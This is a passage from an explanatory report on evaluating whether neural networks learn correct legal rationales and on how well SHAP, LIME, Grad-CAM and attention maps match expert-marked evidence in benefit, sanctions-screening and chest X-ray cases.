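The reported error rates fit this supposition well. The three-layer network was wrong on 3.17% of all 1,024 cases, or about 32 cases. If all of these errors were among the 912 "no" cases, the error rate there was 3.56%. Half of the cases in the ordinary test are "no" cases, so its error rate should be half of that, 1.78%, and the reported rate is 1.77%. The same calculation works for the other two networks. The supposition also makes sense if the networks had seen every "yes" case during training.

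The two tables cannot both be averages over the same networks, even though outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 they fall. If 21% of the outputs for lawful cases were above 0.5, the average for all lawful cases would be at least 0.10, but the reported average is 0.018. Similarly, if 32% of the outputs for non-imputable cases were below 0.5, the average for all non-imputable cases could not exceed 0.84.

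A likely explanation is that the second table describes a single network, because 14/16 is exactly 0.875 and 1/56 rounds to 0.018. A network with 14 mistakes on non-imputable cases and one on lawful cases would score 89.1% and 99.4% on the two tests, and neither score would be unusual given how much the runs varied. But 0.875 is also the share of "yes" cases in the imputability set, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. Steging gave a third figure in his talk, a Matthews correlation of 0.2582 on the imputability test, where 1 is perfect. If all the mistakes were on "no" cases, an accuracy of 91.45% would give a correlation of about 0.54, and 14 mistakes out of 16 would give 0.33, so his figure matches neither table.

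The accuracies still support the main finding, but in a weaker form. The networks with one and three layers wrongly predicted a duty to pay in about 70% of the non-imputable cases, and the network with two layers did so in about 45%. The three-layer network got only about five of the 16 non-imputable cases right, barely more than the four or five it had probably seen in training. It got about 44 of the 56 lawful cases right after seeing about 15 of them, so it had learned something general about unlawfulness. But its error rate on these cases was about one in five, far from 0.018, so it had not learned unlawfulness almost perfectly, as it had seemed.

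### When the formula and the court disagree

All of these scores measure how well a network learned the formula. They measure how well it learned Dutch tort law only if the formula captures the law correctly, which is harder to achieve for a real statute than for an invented one.

In 1958 the Dutch Supreme Court decided a case about a military aeroplane that had damaged an electricity company's power line. A textile factory lost power and claimed compensation from the State. The statutory duty that the State had violated was not meant to protect the factory, but the court made the State pay because the State had created a dangerous situation contrary to unwritten law. In Zheng and Verheij's analysis of the case, vst and vun are true and prp is false. With these values c5 fails, so the formula gives no duty to pay, and a network that agreed with the Supreme Court would be marked wrong. Of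 the 1,024 cases, 28 have these three values and meet the conditions on damage, causation and imputability.

The formula's treatment of justification is also debatable. The article lists three kinds of unlawful act and, read literally, makes an exception for justified acts of all three kinds. The formula applies the exception to violations of rights and statutory duties but not to violations of unwritten law. This may be sensible, if a judge who calls conduct improper has already considered any justification. But the literal reading would change 42 of the 112 "yes" cases to "no".

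The feature that c3 and c5 share, the violation of a statutory duty, causes a different problem. The designer of the unlawfulness test cannot vary it freely, because a violated duty with the wrong purpose would make c5 fail. The test therefore leaves out all such cases, and only a separate test of c5 could show how a network handles them. Steging and colleagues didn't build one. Counted the same way, it would have 22 × 7 = 154 cases, 42 of them without a duty to pay. If two conditions overlap so much that one never fails without the other, no case can isolate either.

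The data has a single yes-or-no feature for whether an act violates unwritten law about proper social conduct, but this may be the hardest question in the case. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a Coca-Cola employee who had left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, so that a customer on his way to the toilets fell in. The court weighed how serious the likely harm was, how probable it was, how useful the activity was, and how difficult precautions would have been. It found that the company had acted unlawfully, but the customer had to bear half the damage because he was partly at fault. A network trained on the ten features receives the result of this weighing as an input, so it can pass every dedicated test without being able to do the weighing itself.

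Until 1919, only violations of rights and statutory duties were unlawful under Dutch tort law. That year the Supreme Court heard the case of Cohen, a printer who had bribed an employee of his competitor Lindenbaum for commercial information. The court of first instance had rejected Lindenbaum's claim on that basis, but the Supreme Court decided that a violation of unwritten law was enough. If an expert with perfect knowledge of the law had built a test set in 1918, its answer key would have been wrong a year later.

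For fields without a complete written rule, Steging's advice in the talk is to "test what you do know." An expert who cannot state the whole law may still be sure that one change to a case should alter the outcome, or that another should not. Knowing this takes much less knowledge than writing a formula. *Which Changes Matter* (2026) builds on this idea for language models that apply Chinese criminal law. Its 8,000 altered cases test whether a system's answer changes when the legally relevant facts change and stays the same otherwise.

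### Training data with gaps and mistakes

The tort-law networks learned from error-free cases, which real courts and officials cannot supply. Steging and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2023 study of the right to a fair trial, which added retraining as a fourth step. This time they gave every condition its own test, with a dedicated set of 5,000 cases for each of the five issues.

They then made the training data worse in three ways, one at a time. They reduced the number of cases to as few as ten, reversed a share of the facts at random without changing the verdicts, or replaced a share of the facts with 0.5 to mean "unknown". At each level, they compared a network trained on ordinary cases with one trained on cases in which at most one issue failed, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

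The second network did better at every training set size. When facts were reversed, it stayed ahead up to an error rate of about 40% on the dedicated tests and 30% on the ordinary test. When facts were missing, it stayed ahead until no facts were left. Steging and colleagues consider an error rate above 30% uncommon in practice, since it would mean about ten wrong facts in an average case.

These random errors partly cancel out, but real ones probably do so less. The researchers expect inconsistent data partly because courts change their interpretation of the law, so a case that counted as a violation twenty years ago might not count as one today. Such a change pushes all the older cases in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that reversing verdicts, or groups of related facts, might have been more realistic. They also note that anyone who has the whole rule could use it to decide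 the cases directly, and would get better results than the networks did.

The cases were still artificial, because using real judgments would have required legal experts to read them and mark the 32 facts by hand. The same team's later paper on language models, *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025), also used generated cases, in the form of puzzles about conflicting witnesses. The test sets in the 2023 study contained no errors. The results therefore show that retraining can work despite bad training data, but not what to do when the test labels may be wrong.

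### Cases without a known correct outcome

For real court cases, even the correct labels may be uncertain. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of recovery after cardiac arrest, uses the term *label indeterminacy* for situations in which some correct labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them relies on untestable assumptions. For example, if doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

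*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) identifies the same problem in legal data. When the parties settle, nobody knows how the court would have ruled, and when the loser doesn't appeal, nobody knows whether a higher court would have overturned the judgment. Leaving such cases out doesn't solve the problem, because people don't settle or appeal at random. Even if every hard case has one right answer, which legal philosophers have long disputed, the records may not contain it.

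To see how much this matters, Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model on the facts of fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most of these cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges and whose decisions are final. The data contained 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases. The researchers treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct and the correct outcomes of the Chamber cases as unknown, then compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. The usual way is to accept the Chamber's verdict. The others included dropping the Chamber cases, copying the verdict of the most similar Grand Chamber case, counting a violation if at least one judge voted for it, and keeping only unanimous decisions.

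For one Chamber case, the model's average output was 0.02 (almost certainly no violation) after training on unanimous decisions, and 0.93 (almost certainly a violation) when one judge's vote was enough to count a case as a violation. A second case showed an equally large gap. Steging and Zbiegień looked at both cases and found nothing that explained the gaps.

The choice of answer key also changed which method looked best. On the Matthews correlation, scaled from −100 to 100, the usual method scored 14.43 on later Chamber cases and −4.67 on later Grand Chamber cases. Training on Grand Chamber cases alone scored 0.14 on the Chamber cases and 18.74 on the Grand Chamber cases. These numbers are uncertain because the Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases, the second method's training sets had 116 each, and its score of 18.74 had a standard deviation of almost 20. All the models predicted poorly,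 so chance may account for part of the disagreement between them. Steging and Zbiegień offer the experiment as an illustration and don't recommend any of the nine methods.

Asking experts for the missing verdicts may not help much either. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon asked people to predict verdicts from descriptions of the facts. The facts alone were not enough for accurate predictions, whether or not people had a legal background.

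## SHAP and LIME applied to the same welfare-benefit networks

Designing a dedicated test requires someone who knows the rule. Feature-attribution tools need only a trained model and some cases, so if they could show that a network ignores a condition, much of the expert's work would be unnecessary. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) applied SHAP and LIME, two of the most common of these tools, to the welfare-benefit networks. They already knew the networks' faults from the dedicated tests.

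### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members, and the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output as the winnings. SHAP reveals the features of the case one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. That change depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The score of feature *i* is

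φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

SHAP's documentation includes an example model that outputs 1 if two binary features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.25. When both features are 1, learning the first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and learning the second raises it to 1. The feature learned first therefore gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of 0.375. The average output plus the two scores equals 1, the model's output.

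With 64 features there are about 18 billion billion possible sets, so SHAP usually has to estimate the scores from a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill the gaps, for example with values from other cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that how to fill them is a choice. Using random cases gives the same scores as using cases that match the known features only if the features are independent. In type A data they are not quite independent, because half the applicants meet all six conditions by design. Steging and colleagues don't say which method they used.

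### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* and produced the marked patches in the husky study. It makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on all of them. Then it fits a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the importance scores. This can work because a complicated model may still behave simply near a single case. If it doesn't, there may be no faithful explanation of this form, according to the LIME paper.

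SHAP and LIME contain no knowledge of pensions or hospitals, so they can reveal problems that nobody suspected. When LIME was applied to the newsgroup classifier that scored 94% on its test data, one of the influential words was "Posting". It occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The designer of a dedicated test would have had to suspect the word beforehand.

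### One applicant and four bar charts

The comparison covered networks with one, two and three hidden layers, each trained on type A or type B data, with 2,400 or 50,000 cases. Steging and colleagues ran SHAP on 500 type A test cases. LIME has no method for combining explanations of single cases into an overall one, so they looked at ten LIME explanations for each of the twelve combinations, 120 in all. These didn't contradict the SHAP results. This is somewhat reassuring because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But SHAP and LIME both give one number per feature, so they could easily miss the same problems.

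The worked example is the 84-year-old woman from Steging's talk, who meets all six conditions. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 type A cases, correctly found her eligible. SHAP and LIME both gave high scores to all the relevant features except gender, patient type and distance. The low score for gender is right, because at 84 she would also qualify if she were a man. Steging and colleagues attribute the other two low scores to the difficulty of the distance condition.

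One feature, the contribution she had missed, counted noticeably against her. The rule allows one missed contribution, so this bar is not a legal reason to refuse her. It still makes sense as a Shapley score, because with random contributions the chance of meeting the condition is 6 in 32, and it drops to 2 in 32 once we learn that one is missing.

SHAP charts ranked the 20 features with the highest average impact. For the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, most of the relevant features ranked high, even though the data included 52 noise features. But gender and patient type were absent from the chart, and distance scored about as low as the noise. This network scores 50.05% on the Patient-Distance test, as if it granted everyone the benefit, so SHAP had revealed a real fault. For the network trained on 2,400 type B cases, all twelve relevant features had a clear impact except gender,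 which stayed fairly low.

With 50,000 type A cases, patient type and distance rose to high positions and the noise features fell. The network scored 64.44% on the Patient-Distance test, although this chart makes it look sound. If all its mistakes on that test were wrong payments, it refused only about 29% of the people it should have refused because of their distance.

The missing gender bar is weaker evidence than the missing patient type. Gender decides the outcome only between the ages of 60 and 64. About 250 of the 500 explained cases should be eligible, and if half of those are women with ages spread evenly from 60 to 100, about 15 of them would be refused if they were men. The 500 type A cases would also include almost no men refused only because they are between 60 and 64. Gender would therefore get a low average score even with a perfect network. Steging and colleagues allow for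 this with the networks that had better training data, but they count the missing gender bar against the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. The chart alone doesn't show whether that network failed to learn the gender condition.

### Using a feature and using it correctly

The distance condition is an *exclusive or*: exactly one of the statements "the patient is an in-patient" and "the spouse lives 50 miles away or more" must be true. Bench-Capon's reversed network of 1993 could not pick up such a condition. Half of all eligible applicants are married to in-patients and half live far away, so both features come out near the neutral 0.5, as if they didn't matter.

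Shapley values do better. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) applied several importance measures to an exclusive-or problem. The built-in measure of XGBoost, a popular learning program, gave all the credit to one of the two features, while the Shapley methods divided it equally. SHAP can therefore detect that a network uses patient type and distance without necessarily showing how the network combines them.

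Suppose a model correctly applies the distance condition and nothing else. Half of all applicants pass, so the average output is 0.5. For an in-patient's wife who lives 10 miles away, learning only the patient type or only the distance leaves the expected output at 0.5. Whichever feature is learned second raises it to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 0.25. Both features also get 0.25 for an out-patient's wife who lives 90 miles away, although her patient type and distance are the opposite.

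The bar charts leave out even more information because they show only the average size of the scores, not whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. The table applies the Shapley formula to four made-up models, with distances spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles and equal numbers of in-patients and out-patients.

| What the model does | Right answers on the distance condition | Average importance of patient type | Average importance of distance |
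|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the condition correctly | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Applies the exact opposite | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refuses only in-patients' spouses at 80 miles or more and out-patients' spouses under 20 miles | 70% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Pays everybody | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A model that gets every case wrong produces the same chart as one that gets every case right. The third model reacts only to extreme distances, yet its score for distance is almost the same as the correct model's. Only the last model's fault is obvious, because it doesn't use the features at all. The real networks showed the same pattern. SHAP exposed the network that ignored distance but not the one that misused it, which fits Steging and colleagues' point that a system can "know what is important without knowing why".

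Features with unequal influence can also get equal scores. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the features are independent and each averages zero. When all three equal 1, they get the same score, but changing x₂ or x₃ moves the output twice as far as changing x₁ by the same amount.

The scores for single applicants keep their signs, and they make the evidence against SHAP and LIME less complete than Steging and colleagues suggest. They conclude that nobody could tell from the explanations alone that the network trained on 50,000 type A cases was unsound. But when the tools explained a network of this kind's decision about the 84-year-old woman, who lives 74 miles from the hospital, they gave low scores to her patient type and distance. Both should count clearly in her favour under the correct rule, so the low scores were a warning, though it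 was not visible in the average over 500 cases. (The third model in the table would give her patient type a score of exactly zero.) A reader has to know why she qualifies to recognise the warning, and a reader who knows that could instead change her distance to 10 miles and check whether the network still classifies her as eligible.

### A second benefit, where the worse network looked better

Bram Rijsbosch repeated the exercise in *Responsible AI: Behind the Rationale of Neural Networks* (2021), a bachelor's thesis that Steging supervised. He used the hospital benefit and a simplified version of the Dutch childcare benefit. He chose the childcare benefit because the Dutch tax authorities, using a self-learning risk model, had wrongly pursued thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. His version has six conditions, 15 relevant features and 85 noise features.

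A network with one hidden layer, trained on 28,000 type A cases, scored 98.57% on an ordinary test. On dedicated tests, it scored 62.85% for the condition on nationality and residence permits and 69.21% for the one on daycare hours and hourly rates. A SHAP chart showed that the network used every relevant feature. Rijsbosch warns that the chart might make a reader without enough knowledge of the field more willing to accept the network.

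He then trained the network on refusals that each failed only one condition. The two weak scores rose to 90.93% and 94.84%. In the new chart the noise features had less impact, which correctly suggested an improvement, but the network now seemed to make hardly any use of the number of daycare hours. Anyone who judged the two networks by whether all the relevant features appeared would have picked the wrong one.

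### Would other tools need less of the expert?

Steging and colleagues conclude that evaluating rationales requires a separate method. Their results support this for SHAP's average scores and for LIME, which they tested on ten cases per combination. Other tools, most obviously those that score features jointly, might do better.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) extends SHAP from a list of scores to a matrix that separates each feature's own effect from its effects in combination with others. In an example from SHAP's documentation, one feature affects the output only when multiplied by another. Its own effect is 0, and its entry with the other feature is 0.25. For a model that applies the distance condition correctly, patient type and distance would have no effect of their own, and their joint effect would average 0.5. For the model that reacts only to extreme distances, the joint effect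 would average 0.2. The difference between 0.5 and 0.2 is much clearer than the difference between 0.24 and 0.25.

Joint scores would therefore have had a better chance of exposing the 64.44% network, though nobody seems to have tried them on it. They would still need an expert to interpret them, because the exact opposite of the rule also gives an average joint effect of 0.5, and 0.2 looks too low only to someone who knows that distance and patient type should always work together. There are also many scores to read. The 64 features form 2,016 pairs, and the contributions condition depends on five features at once, which makes 7.6 million possible groups. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) provides software for interactions of any size, but a person still has to decide which ones to look at.

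Written rules would be easier to check. One could train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network's answers, and then compare its rules with the law. Any benefits officer would recognise the fault in a rule like "refuse in-patients' spouses at 80 miles or more". But the readable model must be trained on cases that reveal how the network treats distance. Very few type A applicants do, for the same reason that the network itself had so few useful examples to learn from.

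In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues (2025) learned rules from the outcomes of decided cases instead of from a network's answers. Their system uses neural networks only to pick out the facts from a written description of each case, and a separate program then learns the rules. They tested it on the public data for the hospital benefit and Dutch tort law. Given the correct facts of every benefit case and more than 500 examples, the program learned rules that predicted outcomes about as well as a decision tree. But even with correct facts, the rules were often long and hard to follow. The formula for the tort law has five conditions, but in the rules they print for it, one exception lists eight of the ten facts, and the exceptions are numbered up to at least 29.

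The rules that Možina and colleagues obtained with an expert's help were far more readable. Anyone can see that they leave out gender, but only a reader who knows that men qualify five years later than women would recognize the omission as a mistake.

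## Comparing explanations with evidence marked by experts

Someone who knows the law has to read each new SHAP chart from scratch. Experts can instead mark the evidence that matters in each case once, and a program can then score any number of explanations by how closely they match the marks. Marks are also easier to compare than reasons written out in full. In 2022, one early attempt had finance specialists rate the features of bank transfers, and another had radiologists outline disease on chest X-rays.

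### Rating the features of a bank transfer

Banks check international transfers against sanctions lists and have to halt the suspicious ones. In *SancScreen* (2022), Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues published data from a real screening system. Each transfer has 19 features and a label, STOP or GO. Fourteen features are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a person's name appears in the reference data, and five are numbers, such as how many countries are involved. The meaning of three features is a trade secret.

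Experts in sanctions screening reviewed 753 transfers (519 GO and 234 STOP). Knowing the correct label, they rated every feature from −3, "very much for STOP", to +3, "very much for GO", with 0 for features that didn't matter, which produced 14,307 ratings. Jakobs and colleagues don't say how many experts did the work, how long it took or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how well one expert's ratings would have scored against another's.

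The researchers trained a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on other transfers. They then tested both models on a million transfers, three of which were suspicious, and both caught all three. The network also stopped 22,083 harmless transfers (2.2%) and the forest 15,657 (1.6%). The paper gives the network's rate as 22%, apparently by mistake. Catching all three is weak evidence of a good model, since a model that catches only half of all suspicious transfers would still catch all three one time in eight.

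Jakobs and colleagues then explained the models' outputs with eight configurations of attribution methods. LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores, work on any model. One version of KernelSHAP replaces missing features with values from training cases, and the other replaces them with zeros. Two configurations of TreeSHAP work only on the forest. Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP work only on the network, because they use the rate at which its output changes with each feature.

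Three distances measured how far each explanation was from the experts' ratings. The first compares how the explanation and the experts rank the features. The second, cosine distance, compares the overall pattern of their scores regardless of scale. The third counts how often they disagree about whether a feature supports GO, STOP or neither. KernelSHAP with zeros did well on all three distances for both models, as did Integrated Gradients with zeros for the network. But the choice of distance could reverse a result. Of the forest's five configurations, one version of TreeSHAP was the closest to the experts' ratings by cosine distance and the furthest by ranking.

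The success of the zeros probably has little to do with the models. Several indicators are 0 for most transfers. If a method also represents a missing feature by 0, it replaces 0 with 0, so the feature scores exactly zero however the model uses it. The experts gave many zeros too, and the last of the three distances directly rewards matching them. Jakobs and colleagues also suspect that the zeros are the main cause.

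The ratings were more useful for finding possible faults in the models. In 96% of cases, the experts judged the number of internal lists containing information from the transfer to be irrelevant. All the methods still gave this feature a noticeable score for some transfers, which suggests that the models sometimes used it. The two configurations with zeros were close to the experts overall but among the worst on this feature. The experts also thought that a match with a bank in the reference data was either uninformative or a reason to stop the transfer, while the models seemed to treat a match as a reason to let the transfer through.

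These could be errors in the models or real patterns in the data that the experts had overlooked. A direct check for the number of lists would be to change only that number and see whether the output changes.

### Precision, recall and overlap

Marks on a picture cover an area, so they need different measures. Suppose a picture is divided into 100 squares. A radiologist outlines 20 of them, an explanation highlights 40, and 15 are in both regions.

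| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the highlighted squares that the expert outlined | 15 / 40 = 0.375 |
| Recall | Share of the outlined squares that the explanation highlighted | 15 / 20 = 0.75 |
| Intersection over union | Squares in both regions, divided by squares in at least one | 15 / (20 + 40 − 15) = 0.33 |

Intersection over union, often called overlap, falls when the explanation misses marked squares or highlights others. If the 40 highlighted squares had included all 20 outlined ones, the overlap would be only 0.5. The *hit rate* is more lenient. It counts a hit whenever the strongest point of the explanation lies inside the expert's outline, so the size of the highlighted region doesn't matter.

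### Five radiologists and seven kinds of heat map

A *saliency map*, or heat map, colours the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's output. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven ways of making such maps on ten findings in chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School reported the study under the title *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. It uses an image network's last layers, which record how strongly each of many visual patterns is present in each cell of a coarse grid. Grad-CAM weights each pattern's grid by the pattern's influence on the score for the finding, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values.

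Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines of the findings on 668 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three others, with 9, 10 and 18 years of experience, separately outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Comparing their annotations with the reference outlines gives a human benchmark, which *SancScreen* lacks.

Across nine of the findings, Grad-CAM's average hit rate was 59.9% and the radiologists' was 80.1%. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. Its hit rate on lung lesions was about two thirds lower than the radiologists', but it reached 81.8% on enlargement of the central area between the lungs. Grad-CAM's map could be poor even when the network was accurate. On the tenth finding, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the hit rate was only 36%, although 97% of the time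 the network gave an X-ray with a device a higher score than one without.

The radiologists' 80.1% means that in about one case in five, the point they chose lay outside their colleagues' outline. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that their outlines also typically covered only 68% of the area of their colleagues', although both groups had the same instructions. With that difference in size, two radiologists who agree perfectly on the location can't get an overlap above 0.68. This may help explain why, in the 2022 study, Grad-CAM's overlap with the key was unexpectedly more than twice the radiologists' on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Heat maps tend to be large, so they have an advantage when the key's outlines are large and the radiologists' are small.

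Some findings can also be located without examining the image. Qiu moved the box that each method had drawn, without resizing it, to a random place or to the centre of the picture. By a lenient standard, a relocated box matched the radiologists' box in every case of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, because the heart is always near the middle. On the 2022 X-rays, the boxes from Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, were clearly more accurate than their relocated copies on only two or three findings, out of eight to ten that could be tested. The radiologists' boxes were more accurate than their relocated copies on four to seven, depending on the scoring rule and on which group's outlines were treated as correct.

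A heat map has no edges, so someone also has to choose a cut-off for where the highlighted region ends. Qiu's standard cut-off for class activation mapping gave boxes almost six times as large as the radiologists' boxes. A stricter cut-off made them about twice as large as the radiologists' and raised the share of matches from 52.7% to 58.8%, without any change to the maps.

### Newer models on the same X-rays

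The 2022 outlines have become a common benchmark, so many studies can reuse the radiologists' work. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) used them in *Beyond Diagnosis* to test general language models that accept images. They laid an 8 × 8 grid over each X-ray, named the finding in the prompt and had the model select the cell where it was most prominent. A cell counted as a hit if at least half of it lay inside the outline.

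| Who or what chose the spot | Average hit rate, nine findings |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.9% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| Grad-CAM on the 2022 network | 59.9% |
| Radiologists | 80.1% |

GPT-4 beat GPT-5 on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, by 89.1% to 72.0%, but it repeatedly named the central cells, and a box in the middle of the image would also have scored well. On edema, fluid in the lungs, GPT-4 kept choosing a central cell, often over the heart, and did much worse than GPT-5. Both GPT models once located a collapsed lung in the patient's shoulder. A radiologist who reviewed the misses judged 6.3% of GPT-5's choices anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4's and 29.9% of MedGemma's.

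This test measures whether a model can locate a finding. It doesn't test an explanation, because the model didn't make the diagnosis, and a model that can point to a lesion on request may still use something else to diagnose one.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) returned to heat maps in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. On 520 of the findings from the 2022 benchmark, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

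Heat maps would still be useful if doctors could recognize a wrong prediction from a map in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the original hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms. For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest instead of the rest of the picture. They then compared correct reports with false alarms at the original hospital. The correct report had the more concentrated map 48% of the time for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer, which is no better than chance. The network's confidence was higher for the correct report about 65% of the time.

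In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps carried some information (62%), but a rule that combined confidence with the maps, fitted at the original hospital, did worse there than confidence alone. At the original hospital, more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors, so the rule treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that plausible maps fail to reveal false alarms because strong but misleading evidence for a disease usually lies in the chest too. Their measure is loose, since a map can lie in the chest and miss the lesion completely. Checking maps against the lesion's exact location might work better, but a hospital doesn't have a radiologist's outline for a new patient.

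### What a low score can mean

When an explanation misses the marked evidence, the model may have used that evidence and the explanation failed to show it, or the explanation may be correctly showing that the model used something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the poor maps were due to the explanation method or the model. For the support devices, the network may have recognised the tubes while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. The network may also have relied on something else that patients with tubes tend to have in common, in which case the map was faithful.

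The same doubt applies to a large recent test of models that combine text and images. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 28,000 questions, built with three doctors and each tied to a marked region of a medical image. The regions came from more than 40 existing public datasets, and GPT-4 drafted the questions, which the doctors reviewed and corrected. The explanations were attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each patch of the image as it answers. In all eight medical models, attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs.

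Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to base their answers on the relevant parts of medical images. This conclusion assumes that attention shows what the answers depend on. They have some evidence for that assumption, because suppressing attention to supposedly irrelevant regions improved the models' answers on six other sets of medical questions. But a study of other medical models, described below, found that attention was a poor guide to what changed the answer.

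A high score is also ambiguous. Qiu created a map called PACE by multiplying a network's class activation map by a second map showing where an X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. The network doesn't receive this second map as input, so the map can't influence its predictions. Qiu compared three kinds of map against 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on another set of X-rays, counting a box as matched if the overlap was at least 0.1. To estimate faithfulness, Qiu covered each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the network's score changed, and correlated the changes with the map.

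| Map | Boxes matched | Correlation with the effect of covering cells |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 52.7% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

The two columns rank the maps in opposite order. PACE finds disease best and describes the network worst, in both cases because it adds information that the network didn't have. Its lead in the first column depends on how a map is turned into a box, since it came last under two other methods, but it was the least faithful on all three networks that Qiu tested. The correlations are low for every map, even though the values in a class activation map add up exactly to the network's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, as Chapagai and colleagues point out. Covering cells is therefore also an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

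The match between an explanation and expert marks measures the explanation's plausibility. A close match is valuable if the explanation is meant to help a doctor find a lesion, but using it as evidence of how the model reached its prediction requires further information about the model.

### Hiding the marked evidence

If we already know that a model relies on the marked evidence, an explanation that points elsewhere must be wrong, so the comparison tests faithfulness. DFKI repeats the advice to score only cases in which the model's prediction is both correct and confident. This excludes the model's mistakes, but a correct prediction can still rely on the wrong evidence, as when the wolf detector classified most of its pictures correctly by using the snow. A model may also use valid evidence that the experts didn't mark.

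A more direct check is to hide the marked region and see whether the answer changes, much as researchers delete words that people have marked in a text. Hiding any part of an image may disturb a model, so researchers also need to test the effect of hiding another region of the same size. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran this test on CheXagent, a language model specialised in chest X-rays. They measured the *margin*, how strongly the model favoured its answer. On X-rays from a dataset called PadChest, hiding the radiologist's box reduced the margin by only 0.038 more than hiding a random region did, a difference that could be due to chance. On X-rays from the hospitals in Hanoi, the difference was 0.568, and it rose to 0.692 when the researchers blurred the regions instead of greying them out. The model used the marked evidence in the Hanoi X-rays but apparently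 not in PadChest, so researchers can't assume that a result from one set of images holds for another.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also covered the patches of each image one at a time, which shows where the answer depends on the image at all. They compared the results with the models' attention on PadChest:

| Model | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Effect of covering patches that came from inside the box |
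|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Qwen3-VL would look the best of the three if the explanations were compared only with the boxes, but almost everything that affected its answers lay outside the box. Its figures also come from a coarser grid, so small differences between the models mean little. MedGemma was more sensitive to the marked evidence than its attention suggests, so its low score in the first column is partly due to an inaccurate explanation. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there is no point in asking which part of the image it used.

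Covering each patch in turn takes 256 extra runs per image, and Liu and colleagues avoided such tests because of the computation required. Hiding only the marked box and one random region takes two extra runs. But the model's answer may stay the same, as it may when clues are deleted from medical exam questions, because similar evidence remains, such as fluid on the other side of the chest.

The test also can't show that the model uses only the marked region. Suppose that hiding the radiologist's box changes the answer, and a heat map covers both the box and a tube next to it. Including the tube lowers the map's precision and its overlap with the box, but the map is right to include it if the model used it. A map that leaves out the box is wrong whether or not the model used the tube. So when hiding the marked region changes the answer, low recall is good evidence against an explanation,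 but low precision may occur because the model also uses something outside that region.

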